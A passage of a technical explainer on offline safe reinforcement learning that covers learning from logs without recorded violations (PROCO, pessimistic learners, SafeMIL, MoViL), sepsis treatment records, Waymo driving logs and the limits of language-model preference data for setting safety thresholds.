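where M measures the size of the function classes and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The data must cover the best policy among those that meet the limit. The function classes must contain that policy's weights and the value functions of every policy the learner considers. Some policy must also meet every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

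In this bound, the number of records grows with the square of C. Tightening the van's limit from 0.30 to 0.10 raises C from 2 to 14 and multiplies the number of records by 49. A limit of zero leaves no margin, so the theorem applies only if the designer first loosens the limit slightly.

The constraint also weakens the "best effort" guarantee of ordinary pessimism. Without constraints, Ko and colleagues' learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. With constraints, they prove this only for the best permitted policy, so their theorem gives no guarantee if the data cover a fairly good safe policy but not the best one.

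Ko and colleagues compared their method with others on eight simulated robot tasks, and only theirs stayed within the safety limit on all eight. On three tasks, its reward was close to zero or negative, on a scale where 1 is the best in the benchmark.

### States that are safe but doomed

These theorems assume that the learner knows the cost of every state and action. Logs from dangerous settings may contain no steps that incur a cost, because operators intervene first. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall and its own brakes need a metre to stop it. When it is half a metre away, an operator triggers a stronger emergency brake. The last recorded state shows no collision, so an analyst labels it safe, even though the robot would have hit the wall whatever it did if the operator had not intervened.

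Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from there. To express this as a number, let h(s) be positive if state s violates the constraint and negative otherwise. The feasibility value is the worst label that the best policy cannot avoid:

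$$V(s)=\min_\pi\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The feasibility value of a state s is negative exactly when s is feasible. Learners estimate it by working backwards from violations, much as value iteration works backwards from rewards. In a log without violations, the constraint function h is −1 everywhere, so the estimate is also −1 everywhere, including half a metre from the wall. The estimate therefore gives the learner no reason to stop there, and the learner will keep driving if the reward favours speed.

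Imitation fails too, because the robot's own recorded actions took it to the wall and the emergency brake belonged to the operator.

### Simulating the missing violations

Xue and colleagues propose a method called PROCO, which supplies the missing violations from a verbal safety rule and a learned model of how the robot moves:

1. Give a language model the safety rule in words and a description of the robot's sensors. Ask it to write a function that labels states as safe or unsafe and is somewhat stricter than the rule.
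2. Test the function on up to 100 unsafe records kept for this purpose, all of which it should flag. It should also flag between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it fails either test, report the result to the language model and ask for a new version.
3. Train seven models to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the five that predict best on held-out data.
4. Start from recorded states and simulate a few steps ahead, adding random noise to the policy's actions. Count a step as unsafe if any of the five models predicts an unsafe state, and keep only the simulated runs that contain a violation.
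5. Relabel the original records with the new function, then estimate the feasibility value from both sets. For simulated steps, use the worst of the five predicted next states.
6. Pass this value to an existing offline safe learner, which trains its policy on the original records only.

In one task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not to touch pillars. The language model's first function used distances of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe records. Its second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. After that feedback, its final function used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

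Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, after deleting all unsafe records from the training data. They added PROCO to three existing learners, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. The cost limit in the table is 1, which corresponds to ten unsafe steps per episode.

| Learner | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
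| Imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The safety gain is large, but so is the loss of reward. On several tasks, FISOR with PROCO got about as little reward as the worst recorded episode, so some of its safety may come from doing very little. But when an ant-like robot had to circle close to a boundary, PROCO avoided every violation and performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained with many recorded violations.

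Xue and colleagues also restored the deleted violations in stages. FISOR on its own stayed much less safe than PROCO until all of them were back. PROCO became moderately less safe as violations returned, probably because the imitation part of its training then copied some unsafe actions.

### Where model error enters

The verbal rule tells the learner what counts as harm, and the motion model tells it which actions lead there. The motion model is the weaker of the two, because it has to predict collisions after training only on safe movement. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO recognises every doomed state if the true next state is always among the models' predictions, but they acknowledge that real models rarely achieve this. For imperfect models, they show that if a doomed state leads to a violation after t steps, its estimated value is at least

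$$(1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min}+\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)]-\gamma^{t}\,t\,K\,\delta.$$

Here h_min is the label of a safe state, δ is the model's error per step, and K measures how strongly the expected label depends on the predicted distribution of states. The learner detects the danger only if the value is positive. The last term lowers the value and, before discounting, grows with every simulated step. PROCO therefore calls for a strict cost function. If states 0.45 metres from a hazard already count as unsafe, the simulation needs fewer steps to reach an unsafe state.

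The experiments fit this account. Longer simulations made little difference in tasks with a speed limit, where the models were fairly accurate, but reduced safety in navigation tasks, where they were not. Removing the motion model sharply reduced safety. Among the language models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe ones.

The test may overstate how well the method works, because the original data contained many violations, and deleting them still left plenty of records of robots moving right up to hazards. If operators had kept the robots well away from hazards, the motion model would have had to extrapolate much further.

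### When pessimism is enough

Li and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result. They deleted every transition with a cost from 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving either learner any information about costs or limits. Except on the circle tasks, where both incurred high costs, they did about as well as the best specialised safe learner for each task, which had used the full data and was given the cost limit.

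Part of the disagreement comes from different limits. Li and colleagues used an effective limit of 34.29 unsafe steps per episode, compared with ten for Xue and colleagues. Two tasks, in which a simple robot has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, appear in both sets of results and allow a rough comparison:

| Learner, trained without violations | Unsafe steps per episode, easier task | Unsafe steps per episode, harder task |
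|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 | 67 |
| FISOR | 115 | 147 |
| ATAC | 28 | 31 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 12 | 28 |

The two teams prepared their data and chose their settings separately, so small differences between their results mean little. ATAC was still clearly safer than FISOR, but it would have failed the stricter limit on both tasks.

The difference arises because FISOR identifies danger from violation labels, and the filtered data have none. ATAC instead avoids paths that later leave the data (its "survival instinct"). If the records stop half a metre short of the wall, for example, ATAC avoids approaching it.

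Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy never leaves the data's support, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The data may include doomed states, provided they also include behaviour that avoids those states. For the robot, it is enough that in some recorded runs it turns away in time and continues safely. If an operator had to stop every run, no policy could stay within the data, and the theorem would not apply.

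Filtering can cause the same failure by cutting safe routes into pieces. On the easier circle task for the simple robot, ATAC's cost was 2.8 times the limit, while a specialised learner with the full data stayed at 0.7 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that the circle datasets are hard to learn from, since other methods also struggled. But the specialised learner's result suggests that the full data contained useful information that filtering removed or that ATAC could not use.

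How the log marks the end of an episode matters here too, as it did in the Meta-World tests. A final state normally has a future value of zero. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, with γ = 0.99 and ATAC's lowest permitted value of −200.

| Recorded path | Value |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal after 50 steps | −39.5 |
| Operator stops the robot after 5 steps, marked as a final state | −4.9 |
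| Operator stops the robot after 5 steps, marked as cut off | as low as −195 |

Correcting the wrong mark can turn driving at the wall from the best plan in the log into by far the worst, even though the recorded states and actions stay the same.

Removing unsafe transitions also requires knowing which ones were unsafe, so somebody must already have applied the new safety objective to the log. Li and colleagues chose their settings by how well the policies performed in the simulator, as they did in their tests with wrong rewards. Because filtering hides how often violations happened, the filtered log cannot support even the bound on unseen harms that an unfiltered log with no violations would give.

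### Learning what to avoid from a few bad examples

Sometimes a firm has a few records of bad behaviour but cannot tell which steps were to blame. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) study this case in *SafeMIL*, using 50 trajectories that violated a constraint and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. None of the 250 trajectories has reward or cost labels.

An unlabelled trajectory may be just as bad as a known bad one, so comparing them in pairs would often mislead the learner. SafeMIL instead compares a group of K trajectories from the bad set with K from the unlabelled set, and trains a cost function to give the bad group the higher average total cost. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the unlabelled group contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. When α is 10%, this probability is 10% for single trajectories, 81% for groups of 16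 and 99.9% for groups of 64. The learner then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving much less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

Burnwal and colleagues justify the comparison by assuming that all bad trajectories have similar costs. Without that assumption, one safe trajectory does not guarantee a lower average cost, because the rest of the unlabelled group could be unusually bad. Larger groups make this less likely. In the one task where they varied K, costs fell as K grew and then levelled off.

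SafeMIL was safer than every competing method in three tasks with speed limits. It was also safer in one navigation task and competitive in two others, although another method was safer in one of those two. By the team's summary measure, its median safety was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's. The data made the problem easier than it might be in practice, because the team drew the bad trajectories from the quarter with the highest costs and the safe ones from the quarter with the lowest, leaving out borderline cases.

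The method learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, which may not be danger. If most of the courier firm's reported accidents happened in the rain, the learned cost could penalise driving in the rain. The unlabelled set must also contain safe driving for the learner to copy, because the reported accidents show only what to avoid.

### Methods that need recorded violations

Two methods from November 2026 estimate feasibility more accurately or use it better, but they rely on violations in the data. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set of all states that don't violate the constraint. They then shrink it repeatedly, keeping only the states from which some action leads back into the current set:

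$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap\{s:\text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

After ten rounds, the set contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for at least ten more steps. The labels are always yes or no, so distant dangers do not get less weight, as they would under discounting. In a test with a simulated car steering round an obstacle, the set learned by the new method, MoViL, overlapped 99.3% with a precise numerical solution, compared with 94.5% for FISOR. However, MoViL classed 0.4% of unsafe states as safe, while FISOR's only errors were to reject safe states.

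A fixed log does not show every possible action, so MoViL keeps a state only if a large enough share of the recorded behaviour there leads back into the set. Wang and Zhang prove that this recovers a safe region if the behaviour policy stays inside it with at least a minimum probability from every state, the transitions are deterministic and the estimation errors are small. This coverage condition on safe actions can be demanding. In the van log, only about 6% of the records on the school street show slow driving. If fast driving there counted as a violation, MoViL would exclude the whole street at the 10% threshold that Wang and Zhang use, unless the log contained safe runs starting there that were long enough for MoViL to protect.

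MoViL counts physical failures as violations, but not time limits. An operator's emergency stop is neither, so the designer would have to decide how to label it. In a log with no violations or failures of any kind, every label would be "safe" and the set would never shrink.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories. Their method, FOCAL, trains the policy to raise reward in states that look feasible and to reduce violations in states that don't. Before each step, it generates several possible actions and discards those it estimates to be too dangerous.

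MoViL met its cost limits on all 17 of its benchmark tasks, and FOCAL met its limits on all 26 of its own. These limits apply to the average cost per episode, not to every step. In one task, where a simulated car presses buttons, FOCAL's cost was 0.91 of a limit of ten, or about nine units per episode. Keswani and colleagues state that discarding suspect actions reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

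## Reusing medical and driving records for new safety objectives

Teams that test safe learning algorithms in simulators can score every step for safety, then run the finished policy to see how often it does harm. A hospital can seldom do either, because its records contain only what somebody chose to measure and trying out a bad policy could kill patients. A car company is better placed because it can simulate how a car responds to steering, but it still has to guess how other road users would react.

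### Relabelling intensive-care records

Relabelling old records for a new objective takes four steps:

1. Keep the recorded states and actions in their original order.
2. Write the new reward or cost as a function of the recorded variables, and compute it for every step.
3. Train a policy offline on the new labels.
4. Estimate how well the policy would do, from the records alone if nobody can safely try it.

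Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, using 25,370 intensive-care stays from a hospital in Boston. The patients had sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Each state summarised 48 measurements over four hours. Each action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

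The team trained the same learner with four different rewards. One depended only on survival, and two added scores for organ failure or abnormal vital signs. For the fourth, a language model read each patient's discharge summary and rated the stay from 1 (a rapid, possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). The team then fitted a reward for each state and action so that better-rated stays had higher total rewards. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model's ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as closely as the clinicians' ratings agreed with each other.

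Tan and colleagues compared the policies by measuring how far doctors' actual doses were from each policy's recommendations. After adjustment for age and initial severity, stays one standard deviation further from the discharge-summary policy had about 1.6 times the odds of death, and the figure for the survival-only policy was almost the same. But distance from the discharge-summary policy had the strongest link with fewer days free of organ support and with higher doses.

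Tan and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects. This caution is necessary because doctors give high doses to patients who are doing badly, so if a policy recommends low doses, the stays furthest from it will tend to be those of sicker patients. The reward may have the same problem. Patients who need vasopressors tend to have worse stays, so a reward fitted to the ratings can penalise the drug for the effects of the illness it was used to treat.

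Choosing a label can be difficult even when the data are available. *medR* (2026) warns that if a learner is penalised for deaths 60 days after discharge, it may learn to treat stabilising and discharging a patient as a mistake. The paper also reports that a reward based on days without a ventilator gave too little feedback in its group of patients and had to be replaced.

### Missing actions, variables and reasons

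A new label can't show what an untried treatment would have done. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, therefore restricts its policy to treatment intensities that doctors had used. This makes the estimates more reliable, but the policy can't find a safer treatment outside the usual range.

Relabelling also fails if the dataset lacks a variable that the new objective needs. Tan and colleagues treated where patients went after discharge as a sign of how well they had recovered. When they repeated their analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, they had to leave this outcome out because the database did not record it.

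The hardest omission to notice is the reason for an action. If the reason also affects the outcome, the records can make a helpful treatment look harmful, a problem called confounding. Suppose doctors give a drug to 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 135 of 450 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
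| Mild (500) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 138 of 500 (27.6%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but if severity isn't recorded, a learner has only the last row to work from and estimates that the drug doubles the risk. The concentrability coefficient doesn't reveal this error. Half the patients received the drug, so the coefficient for treating everyone appears to be 2. With severity included it is 10, because mildly ill patients who received the drug make up 5% of the records but would make up 50% under the new policy. Pessimism doesn't correct the error either, because its penalties shrink as the number of patients grows, while the bias stays the same.

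Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* when leaving out a variable is harmless. They divide the probability that the new policy takes an action by the probability that the behaviour policy took it. If this ratio is the same for all patients the records don't distinguish, the records determine the new policy's value. If the new policy treats everyone, the ratio is 1/0.9 for severe patients and 1/0.1 for mild ones, so records that leave out severity are not enough.

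The remaining uncertainty can be large. Let x be the share of all patients who are severely ill and would die if treated, and y the same share for mildly ill patients. Even if an analyst knows how often doctors treated each group, the recorded deaths show only that

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.138,\qquad 0\le x,y\le 0.5.$$

The death rate if everyone received the drug, x + y, could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 60%. The true figure is 18%, lower than the 20.3% under the doctors' own decisions, but the data could not show that treating everyone is better, no matter how many patients were added. If doctors had treated both groups equally often, leaving out severity would not have mattered for this question.

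An organisation that still has the full histories can add the missing distinctions before it releases the data. In tests on KuaiRec, a recommendation dataset, Lee and colleagues split each released record into up to 64 categories and reduced the average uncertainty in policy comparisons by a median of 93%. But nobody can restore a doctor's judgement that was never written down. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* says its data may not fully capture factors such as clinical judgement, antibiotic decisions and control of the infection's source. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that learning methods usually rely on the assumption that the records contain every such factor, which it calls "rarely true".

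### Imitation or offline reinforcement learning

Medical records and driving logs mostly show skilled people at work, so a firm could train a policy to copy them without needing a reward. Expert data also closely match the objective the experts were pursuing. But experts make few mistakes, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from one.

As a result, small errors can compound. Suppose a driving policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, and a trip has 100 steps. If the log never shows a car returning to its lane, one mistake may ruin the rest of the trip, and the expected loss is then about 0.001 × 100²/2 = 5 steps per trip. If the policy had learned to recover within two steps, the expected loss would be about 0.2 steps. Doubling the length of the trip would quadruple the loss without recovery, but only double it with recovery.

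Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare imitation with a pessimistic learner on tasks where the total reward is at most 1. With N records, S states, an effective horizon of H and a coefficient of C for the best policy, their bounds on the loss are, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},\qquad \text{pessimistic learner: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}}+\frac{CSH}{N}.$$

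When all the data come from the best policy, C is 1 and the bound for imitation is SH/N. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline learner can guarantee a substantially smaller loss than this without further assumptions. With 100 states (S), a horizon (H) of 10 and 100,000 records (N), the imitation bound is 0.01, while the bound for the pessimistic learner is about 0.11.

If C rises to 1.2, the bound for imitation exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. More records don't help, because the learner copies the experts' departures from the best policy. The pessimistic learner's bound rises only to about 0.12, and it falls to about 0.01 with ten million records. These figures omit the constants, so they show only how the bounds change. A new objective can raise C much further, as it did in the van log.

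Offline reinforcement learning can also outperform imitation on nearly expert data if only a few states require precise actions. A robot can safely cross a wide tunnel in many directions, but it must steer carefully through a narrow doorway. Rewards help the learner identify the many actions that are good enough in the tunnel, whereas imitation tries to copy the expert's exact choice everywhere. In grid-world tests, Kumar and colleagues found that imitation did best on pure expert data, but pessimistic learners did much better when the starting positions changed.

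They also show that somewhat noisy data can be more useful than the same amount of expert data on long tasks. If the noisy data covers the best policy's path well enough, the pessimistic learner's loss can grow with √H, compared with H for imitation. Records of small mistakes and successful corrections would therefore be valuable to the courier firm.

### Sepsis treatment and the AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from old medical records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records when to give sepsis patients fluids and vasopressors, using patient data grouped into four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025) report in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that nearly all later studies copied the four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that steps this long could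 hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. In 2021, Mingyu Lu and colleagues found that using one-hour steps significantly changed the learned policy.

Sun and Tang tested this on 18,377 stays, of which 5.9% ended in death. They trained policies with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and used importance weighting to evaluate them on held-out patients. A policy scored 100 for each survivor and 0 for each death, so its average score is an estimated survival rate. The doctors' score was 94.1. The table shows results for one version of the learner, tested with the same step length used in training.

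| Step length | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

Every interval includes the doctors' score. Sun and Tang also tried a second version of the learner and tested each policy at all four step lengths. Only three of the resulting 32 evaluations gave an interval entirely above the doctors' score. With an effective sample of 48 stays and a death rate of 5.9%, an estimate depends on about three deaths.

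The validation results also show that choosing the policy with the best score is risky. Estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample was very small, and fell as the sample grew. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, although they had to set it by hand. Lee, Tang and colleagues also designed a more careful selection procedure in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), because earlier studies had often risked overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

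A policy can also look good on one measure and bad on another. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned policies on one group of sepsis patients. All seven had a lower estimated death rate than the doctors' 21.4%, but four also had a lower estimated return. One of those four had an estimated return of 0.83, compared with 9.40 for the doctors, although its estimated death rate was 17.3%. Unless the reward reflects something quite different from survival, at least one of the two estimates must be misleading.

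Some errors don't show up in retrospective evaluation. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to study policies trained on records that researchers had divided into regular time steps. These policies adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times, and standard tests on records divided in the same way could not detect the problem.

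The reward weights matter too. OVISS, a study of the drug vasopressin, deducted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for each reduction in the dose of another vasopressor. Ignoring discounting, twenty dose reductions would offset the penalty for one death. *ABC'S of AI* objects that nobody had calibrated these weights against data, and that many small rewards could dominate the policy.

### Treatments to avoid

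The same kind of records may be better for identifying dangerous treatments than for finding the best one, just as the harm log gave a good estimate of the danger of fast driving but not of slow driving.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to sepsis. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. To find such states, they relabel the records twice, first with −1 for death and 0 for everything else, then with +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. Q_D(s,a) is the best achievable value under the first set of labels after giving treatment a in state s. Without discounting, −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest possible chance of death after that treatment.

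A policy π is secure if

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a).$$

For example, if a patient would still have an 80% chance of dying after a treatment, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. In a true dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no policy can satisfy the rule, and the rule gives doctors no guidance.

The study used 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died, and held out a fifth of them for testing. The method gave a treatment a red flag if both sets of values passed chosen thresholds. It flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

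These percentages correspond to about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. About one in eight patients with a long-lasting red flag therefore survived, which would be impossible in a true dead end. Fatemi and colleagues say that doctors should treat the flags as warnings and never use them alone to deny treatment.

The records also don't show whether the other 92 patients could have survived with a treatment that nobody tried. Fatemi and colleagues compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, and found that the two groups had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores until shortly before the first flag. They argue that this rules out the explanation that the groups differed from the start. But patients with similar recorded measurements can differ in ways that only their doctors noticed.

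Decisions to stop treatment add another difficulty. In some cases where a patient asked for treatment to end, Fatemi and colleagues count the last record as death, though the patient may have died hours or days later. A learner trained without data on such requests could wrongly rate the withdrawal of treatment as good care for the very ill. Standard tests might not reveal the error. A paper presented in AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a conference session on sepsis, warns that the usual evaluation measures assess only how well a learner imitates recorded behaviour.

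The sepsis records can support the objective of warning doctors when patients in a similar condition have often died after similar treatment. Researchers can also use them to work out what dose of each drug a new policy would recommend in the recorded states. The records can't yet support a claim that following the policy would reduce deaths, because that would need a prospective trial.

### Driving logs with a safety reward

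Driving logs have an advantage over medical records because engineers know fairly well how a car moves when it steers or brakes, so they can compute the immediate result of an action that no driver took. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study that used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. They split the driving into ten-second segments and replayed them in a simulator, where the learner controlled one car and every other road user repeated its recorded movements.

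The new safety reward could be calculated from only recorded positions and a map. It penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The team combined this reward with imitation in a method called BC-SAC. They compared BC-SAC with ordinary imitation, MGAIL (an imitation method that trains in the simulator) and SAC, which used the reward alone.

The team also trained a model to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs drove them, and used its scores to rank segments by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the car collided or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of segments. The last column shows how far the car travelled along its route compared with the human expert.

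| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, but across all segments MGAIL failed slightly less often. The reward therefore helped most where expert demonstrations were scarce. SAC's weak results show that the demonstrations were still necessary, because a reward for keeping clear of cars and road edges contains little information about how to drive.

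BC-SAC also covered less distance than the imitation methods, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly or stopping. In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, but a large reward worsened performance.

The choice of training records made a large difference even without a reward. Ordinary imitation failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on all 6.4 million segments, and on 5.79% when trained on only the 400,000 in the hardest tenth. But training on only the hardest 1% raised the failure rate to 7.66%, probably because 40,000 segments were too few for a method that learns only from examples.

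The simulator replays other drivers' recorded movements, which limits what can be concluded from these results. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures each for BC-SAC and MGAIL. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures but only six of the MGAIL failures, another car hit the learner's car because the learner had departed from the original recording and the other car could not react. Real drivers might have braked in time, so the simulator may exaggerate the danger. It may also miss some danger, because a replayed driver never swerves in surprise at an unusual manoeuvre.

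With a model of how the car moves, these logs can support an objective of keeping clear of recorded traffic and staying on the road for ten seconds. They could probably support a penalty for running red lights too, because they include the traffic signals. They can't support an objective like never forcing another driver to brake hard, because that depends on how the other driver would respond to something the car didn't do in the recording. They also can't show that the policy would reduce serious injuries, which are too rare to measure over 100,000 miles.

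## Reusing language-model data for new safety criteria

Unlike a hospital, a language-model developer can have a model write a new answer to an old prompt without anyone acting on the result, so it is easy to add answers the dataset lacks. It is harder to find enough dangerous prompts and to judge the answers by the new safety rule.

### Prompts as states, answers as actions

In a single exchange, the prompt x is the state and the whole answer y is the action. The dataset consists of prompts with logged answers, often with labels showing which of two answers someone preferred. The behaviour policy μ is whatever wrote the answers, which may be an earlier version of the same model, a different model or a mixture of several. There are no transitions to learn, so the ratio behind the concentrability coefficient splits into two factors:

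$$\frac{\rho_{\text{new}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{old}}(x)}\times\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Here ρ_old is how often a prompt appears in the data, ρ_new is how often it appears in the usage the designer now judges the model on, and π is the target model.

Suppose users ask an assistant how much of a painkiller they can take. In the log, 90% of the answers state a dose and 9.9% refuse. One in a thousand is careful, meaning it asks about other medicines and suggests talking to a pharmacist. If a new safety rule makes the careful answer the best one, the second factor is 1,000. If these questions make up one prompt in a thousand in the data but one in ten in the safety test, the first factor is 100, and the coefficient is the product of the two, 100,000. A million logged answers would contain about one careful answer to such a question.

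The designer could instead judge the model on ordinary traffic, which makes the first factor 1. But then failures on dangerous prompts would hardly affect the average score, just as rare injuries hardly affected the courier firm's average.

This example groups answers by type. Coverage of exact wordings is far worse because the probabilities of successive tokens (words or parts of words) multiply. If each of an answer's 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the target model than under μ, the whole answer is about 17,000 times as likely.

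### What old preference data leave out

The Helpful and Harmless dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, has two parts. In the helpful part, which makes up about 73% of the data, annotators chose the more helpful of two answers. In the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and annotators identified the more harmful of two answers, ignoring everything else. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), developers have used the dataset to train more than 240 models.

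In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had preferred as harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. A designer who relabelled every preferred answer as "safe" would therefore be wrong more than 40% of the time. Keeping only the acceptable ones would leave about 5,000 of the 42,000 preferred conversations.

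The helpful part can't fill this gap, because it is mostly about other subjects, such as cooking, history and holidays. The harmless part also mentions some groups, including Muslims and Jews, more often than the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on the dataset can make models refuse innocent questions at different rates across demographic groups.

A single preference label can also merge two criteria. Suppose labellers score each answer by its helpfulness minus its harm, and compare answers A and B in two different pairs:

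| Pair | A's lead in helpfulness | A's extra harm | A's lead in score | A's lead if harm counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Labellers prefer A equally often in both pairs because its lead in score is the same. If a new rule triples the weight of harm, B becomes the better answer only in the first pair, but the old labels don't distinguish the two pairs. The safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this problem by ranking answers separately for helpfulness and safety, although it also comes in a version with one merged label. Separate rankings would show that the two criteria conflict in the first pair, but not how much.

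### Comparisons do not fix a safety threshold

Most methods assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

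Let r be a safety score, and suppose the new rule forbids answers that score below zero. If labellers judge A safer than B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher, which is consistent with all of these worlds:

| Score of A | Score of B | Answers the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | both |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | only A |
| −1 | −2 | neither |

More comparisons make the estimated difference more precise but can't rule out any of the three, just as knowing the differences between the courier's routes couldn't show whether to travel at all. The missing number doesn't matter if the aim is only to pick the safest available answer, but it does matter for a rule with an absolute harm limit or a cap on average harm across prompts.

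One remedy is to let labellers reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds this option and sets its reward to zero. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often labellers choose it and how often they reject everything. If 30% choose A, 10% choose B and 60% reject both, A scores −0.69 and B scores −1.79. Labellers who choose an answer prefer A three times out of four, but both answers are unacceptable because they score below zero.

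The share of rejections must stay as the labellers left it. If an engineer rebalanced these data so that only 20% of records were rejections, A's score would rise to 1.10 and A would appear acceptable. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset once had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its developers removed those pairs before training.

In their experiments, the usual method of generating N answers and choosing the highest-scoring one returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. A version that could decline to answer reduced such failures by 70%. However, the zero point is the labellers' standard, which may vary from prompt to prompt. It matches a written safety rule only if labellers reject exactly the answers the rule forbids.

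### How rare answers mislead a reward model

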